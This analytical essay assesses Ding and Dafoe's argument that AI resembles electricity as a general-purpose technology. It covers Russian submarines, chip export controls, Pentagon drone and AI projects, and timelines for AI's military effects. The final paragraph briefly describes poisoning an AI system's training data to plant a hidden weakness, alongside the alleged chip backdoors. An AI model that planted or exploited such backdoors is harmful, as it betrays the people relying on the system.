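Ding and Dafoe use submarines to answer this objection. They find that Russia did not fall as far behind in submarines as in electricity, although poverty, poor organisation or suspicion of new ideas should have held it back equally in both. The Russian navy had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and in 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, Russian submarines of the Bars class sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines there sank 15 in the whole war. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

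The sinkings are a rough measure, because the British total came from only a handful of boats. Ding and Dafoe also list the Bars class among Russia's prewar submarines, but the first of them entered service in 1915. Even so, the Russian record is good enough to cast doubt on the explanation that the navy's leaders were simply hostile to new technology.

The comparison with submarines does much less to rule out poverty as an explanation. A country with few engineers can gather enough of them to build and run a small submarine fleet, but it will have far more trouble finding trained operators for an army of millions. General backwardness would therefore hurt electrification more than submarines even if the electrical industry had no special importance. Tannenberg was also an army's failure, and good submarines are weak evidence about the habits of Russian generals. A footnote about the Russian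 navy's dependence on German wireless equipment in the war with Japan is more useful because it concerns the same service as the submarines.

The submarines also depended on electricity. A diesel-electric boat runs on diesel engines at the surface and on batteries and electric motors underwater. When war broke out, Russia lost its German supplier of engines. Ding and Dafoe admit this in a footnote and attribute it to Russia's weakness in electrification, which would fit their view that electricity affected many other technologies. But a control case should not depend on the technology being studied. Russia's dependence also extended to diesel engines, and a shortage of those points to weak engineering in general, the explanation the comparison was meant to exclude.

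A better test would compare rich countries whose electrical industries differed, perhaps Germany and Britain. Ding and Dafoe say in the draft that their hypothesis should hold even among developed states, which a comparison of Britain and Russia cannot test. German firms were stronger than British ones in much of the electrical industry before 1914, so the theory would seem to imply that the German military gained more from electricity. But Ding and Dafoe's best examples of electrical success in the war are British.

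### Carrying the lesson to other technologies

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and call their study a building block. They say that for it to apply elsewhere, a new technology would have to resemble electricity in relevant ways, and military competition and relations between states would have to be similar enough to those of the late nineteenth century.

Some evidence supports the condition about relations between states. *Technological change and the international system*, a 2021 article in *World Politics* that covers two hundred years, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. Leaders who fear attack or coercion have more reason to adopt them quickly. Several great powers were competing before 1914, so armies and navies may have taken up electricity faster than they would have in a world with one or two dominant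 states.

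## What did the papers say about AI, and how have those claims fared?

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe argue that all three strategic logics apply to AI, but that the infrastructure logic matters most. They complain that the policy debate focused too much on dependency, above all on whether the United States could deny China advanced chips. They suggest that research on economic statecraft encouraged this by concentrating on sanctions and trade.

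Ding and Dafoe found the cumulative logic in only some parts of AI. Platforms such as Facebook and Amazon use data from their users to improve their models, which attracts more users. An armed force would struggle to keep a lead in image recognition for reconnaissance, because the technology builds on published civilian research. A weapon that combines AI with many other complex systems would be much harder to copy.

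The infrastructure logic implies that investors capture only part of the gain from AI and will therefore invest too little in it. Since 2021, however, American technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which does not look like underinvestment. Ding and Dafoe could answer that the underinvestment is in areas such as training workers or adapting AI to small factories, where no single company can expect to collect much of the return. That is plausible, but it changes what a government should pay for, because subsidising another data centre would do little to help in those areas.

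### Chips and export controls

In 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, recommended that the United States keep using export controls to protect its lead in AI hardware, especially in chipmaking equipment. American firms held about half the world market for this equipment, which gave Washington leverage over China. But equipment makers depend on worldwide sales to stay ahead. Ding and Dafoe warned that if American firms stopped selling to China, European and Japanese competitors could take the business and grow stronger.

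In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and tools for making them. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls in 2023, which partly closed the gap that Ding and Dafoe pointed out. The Dutch company ASML, which dominates lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon with light), still sold China a great deal of older equipment. ASML reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024. But ASML had no large American rival in lithography to take sales from, and the American toolmaker Applied Materials also earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China.

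Chinese competitors gained most clearly. Tavenner's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) found from 2025 data that Chinese toolmakers were steadily gaining market share in fabrication tools, particularly those for depositing, etching and cleaning layers on a wafer. Industry insiders in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* said the American-led controls had sped up this growth. They expected mergers because so many firms had entered the market.

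ASML has used the same argument against the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict its sales to China. Its finance chief said in October 2026 that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expected to make about 20% of that year's sales in China, so it had an obvious reason to oppose the bill. Beijing had also been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, so it is hard to say how many Chinese toolmakers would have appeared without the controls.

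Defenders of the controls can point to lithography, where China has made much less progress. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. China also had a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, but it had not yet produced any chips. This resembles the lesson Ding and Dafoe drew from machine tools in the 1980s, that restrictions work best on a product with very few suppliers and less well where many firms can learn to make it.

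The controls may also be slowing Chinese AI. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Tao (2026) cites an American forecast that the gap between the two countries' leading models could widen through 2027. The forecast assumes tighter access to Nvidia's chips and limits on distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Chinese analysts in the same article accepted that tighter controls could partly constrain access to computing power, and thought that demand for affordable AI services could speed the shift to domestic chips.

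Besides making their own chips, Chinese firms can get round a restriction by smuggling chips in or renting computers abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would be diverted to China. The Chinese foreign ministry objected that Washington had overstretched the idea of national security and was disrupting global supply chains, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

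A supporter of export controls could accept most of Ding and Dafoe's theory. Every use of an AI model takes computing power, so a country short of chips will have trouble spreading AI through its economy as well as training the best models. On this view, dependence on chips matters because AI is infrastructure, and Ding and Dafoe were wrong to think that attention to dependencies had come at the expense of attention to infrastructure. They would still be right that a country needs more than chips to spread AI through its economy.

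### Drones and paperwork

In the electricity paper, Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change armed forces mainly through many improvements in communications, intelligence, logistics and support for commanders' decisions. They criticise American and Chinese strategists for concentrating on weapons. American analysts worried about Chinese hypersonic missiles guided by AI, while the Chinese military looked for "trump card" weapons against the United States. Ding and Dafoe add that AI could help equip an army by making factory production lines more efficient and adaptable.

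Ding and Dafoe also say that anyone who claims to know the ultimate military effects of AI deserves deep scepticism. This is in some tension with their own list. The history of electricity is a good reason to doubt that AI's military effects will be limited to weapons, but it cannot show that AI will matter more in logistics than in weapons.

The Pentagon's most prominent project of late 2026 does concern weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A less prominent project fits Ding and Dafoe's expectations better. Lawrence (2026) describes in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* a trial of AI for handling classified material,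 an area where officials blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction".

Even the drone command needs much reorganisation. The memo directs the services on new career fields for robotics, and the new command needs authorisation from Congress. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the department had not adapted its processes for the wide use of autonomous systems. If the command opens on schedule, it will open eleven years after that warning. The command is only a rough guide to the adoption of AI, though, since many drones can be flown by a soldier using remote control.

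*The Logic of Strategic Assets* recounts how the Pentagon's attempt to standardise its software in the 1980s went badly. The air force sent nobody to a conference that officials had called for the purpose, and the common language, Ada, cut military programmers off from commercial software, which was improving faster. One Pentagon executive later said that any existing language would have been a better choice. Ding and Dafoe think this history matters for AI because AI systems are still software, and military AI projects also tend to develop apart from civilian ones.

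### Where the 2050s come from

Ding and Dafoe suggest that the military effects of AI could take until around the 2050s to mature. They add electricity's delay to the early 2010s, when deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had its breakthroughs. But electricity had several delays, and the date changes greatly depending on which one is added to 2012.

| Start | End | Delay | Equivalent date for AI |
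|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb, 1879 | American factories electrify, 1920s | about 40 years | 2050s |
| Light bulb, 1879 | Wide military use, Second World War | about 60 years | 2070s |
| Dynamo, 1866 | Wide military use, Second World War | about 75 years | 2080s |
| Radio enters the British navy, 1900 | Wide use in that navy, 1914 | 14 years | 2026 |

A date in the 2050s matches the electrification of factories better than that of the armed forces. Based on Ding and Dafoe's end point for military electrification, the equivalent date for AI would be at least twenty years later. However, they say in a footnote that the wait for a productivity boost seems to have shortened with each new general-purpose technology. A single use can also mature long before the full range of uses does, as naval radio did.

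Ding and Dafoe contrast their estimate with articles from 2017 and 2018 that expected AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years. That period ends between 2027 and 2038, so neither forecast has been proved wrong yet.

### Could AI shorten its own delay?

Ding and Dafoe say that some AI systems differ from electricity in being autonomous, but they do not work out how this might affect their timetable. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can help people adopt it by writing software that connects it to older equipment, helping to design a new part, or teaching them how to use it. A software company can also send an improved model to all its online customers at once, whereas factory owners had to rewire their buildings one at a time.

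Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology needs 15 years of engineering, then 10 years of training, then 15 years of reorganisation, or 40 years in total. If AI made the engineering five times as fast and halved the training, the total would fall to 3 + 5 + 15 = 23 years. Making the engineering instantaneous would save only another three years. Most of the remaining delay would be the time people take to change budgets, rules and chains of command.

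Armed forces will probably find reorganisation harder than software companies do, because they have to test weapons, protect secret networks and decide who is responsible when a machine makes a mistake. A war or the fear of one could make them reorganise faster, but it would not make the testing easier.

### Many engineers or a few stars?

A military that wants to adapt general AI models to hundreds of tasks needs a lot of competent engineers. Ding and Dafoe think access to a wide pool of these engineers will matter more than star researchers or the most advanced technology. They conclude that leading militaries could keep their advantage if they have stronger ties to civilian AI than their challengers do. They cite Russia and China as weak challengers because Russia's civilian AI sector is very small and China's military has poor links to the country's information technology companies. Their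 source for the poor links in China is a book published in 2013, which is old evidence for a claim about AI.

Companies in a strong civilian industry may also refuse to work with the military. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees objected. In 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The size of the American AI workforce explains neither decision. Companies' willingness to work with the military can change in a few years, faster than a country's supply of engineers does.

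In the strategic assets paper, Ding and Dafoe suggest that skilled people could count as strategic assets, because a country that attracts them benefits from an education that another country paid for. If they are right that military power depends on a wide pool of skilled people, immigration rules for ordinary engineers may matter as much as recruiting famous scientists.

AI that does engineering could weaken this argument. A military with few engineers might run many copies of a capable model instead, and would then be limited mainly by its access to good models and the chips that run them. That would make the dependency logic more important than Ding and Dafoe allowed. The military would still need people who understood its problems well enough to set the work and check it, but perhaps far fewer of them.

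### Later uses of the argument

The European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative rated six fields of digital technology on the three factors in Ding and Dafoe's formula, in a report written before the United Nations' Summit of the Future in September 2024. It added a second table of other properties, presumably because the formula left out things the researchers wanted to compare. The report also describes how, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and economic sanctions returned, an Iranian government office presented the absence of foreign competitors as an opportunity for local firms to "clone and localize" foreign platforms. Chinese toolmakers have had a similar opportunity since 2022.

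Ding extended the argument about diffusion to whole economies in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from dominating new industries, the explanation many scholars had given for the rise of great powers. In his account, spreading the technology requires institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers. The book's cases are Britain in the first Industrial Revolution, the United States in the second, and the rivalry between the United States and Japan in computing. The argument implies that a country could produce the best AI models and still fall behind one that used slightly worse models in far more workplaces.

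Some reviewers of the book objected that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. This is a serious problem for anyone using the theory to make policy. Economists draw up their lists from technologies that succeeded and leave out others that once looked just as promising, such as nuclear power, which many people in the 1950s expected to transform the whole economy. The reviewers were discussing the book, but the electricity paper relies on the same category. AI will at least provide a fairer test than electricity did, because economists were calling it a general-purpose technology by 2018, well before they could know how far it would spread.

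### Oil, bombs and electricity

Russell and McGravey instead chose oil as their comparison, which draws attention to supply and to who can cut it off. But unlike oil, which is used up, a chip lasts for years, so a chip embargo slows the growth of a country's computing power without shutting down the computers it already has.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared AI with nuclear weapons in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track AI chips as they track bomb material, and they expect rival states to deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. Their argument makes most sense if a single very capable system could decide a conflict. Ding and Dafoe expect the effects of a general-purpose technology to come from many separate uses, so their theory is little help in assessing that possibility.

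These comparisons conflict partly because "AI" covers so much. Chips are a bit like oil, a dangerous new capability might call for some of the precautions states take with bombs, and the spread of ordinary AI tools through offices and workshops looks more like electrification. The strategic assets formula doesn't specify how broadly to define an asset. That choice matters a great deal for AI, because a government that asks only whether AI as a whole is strategic will learn almost nothing about which parts to restrict, subsidise or leave alone.

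Ding and Dafoe also sketch a fourth logic, the "poisoned chalice", for products that an adversary can tamper with before they arrive. An attacker who changes even one item in an AI system's training data may be able to create a hidden weakness to exploit later. The same worry applies to chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, designed for sale in China under American export controls. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.
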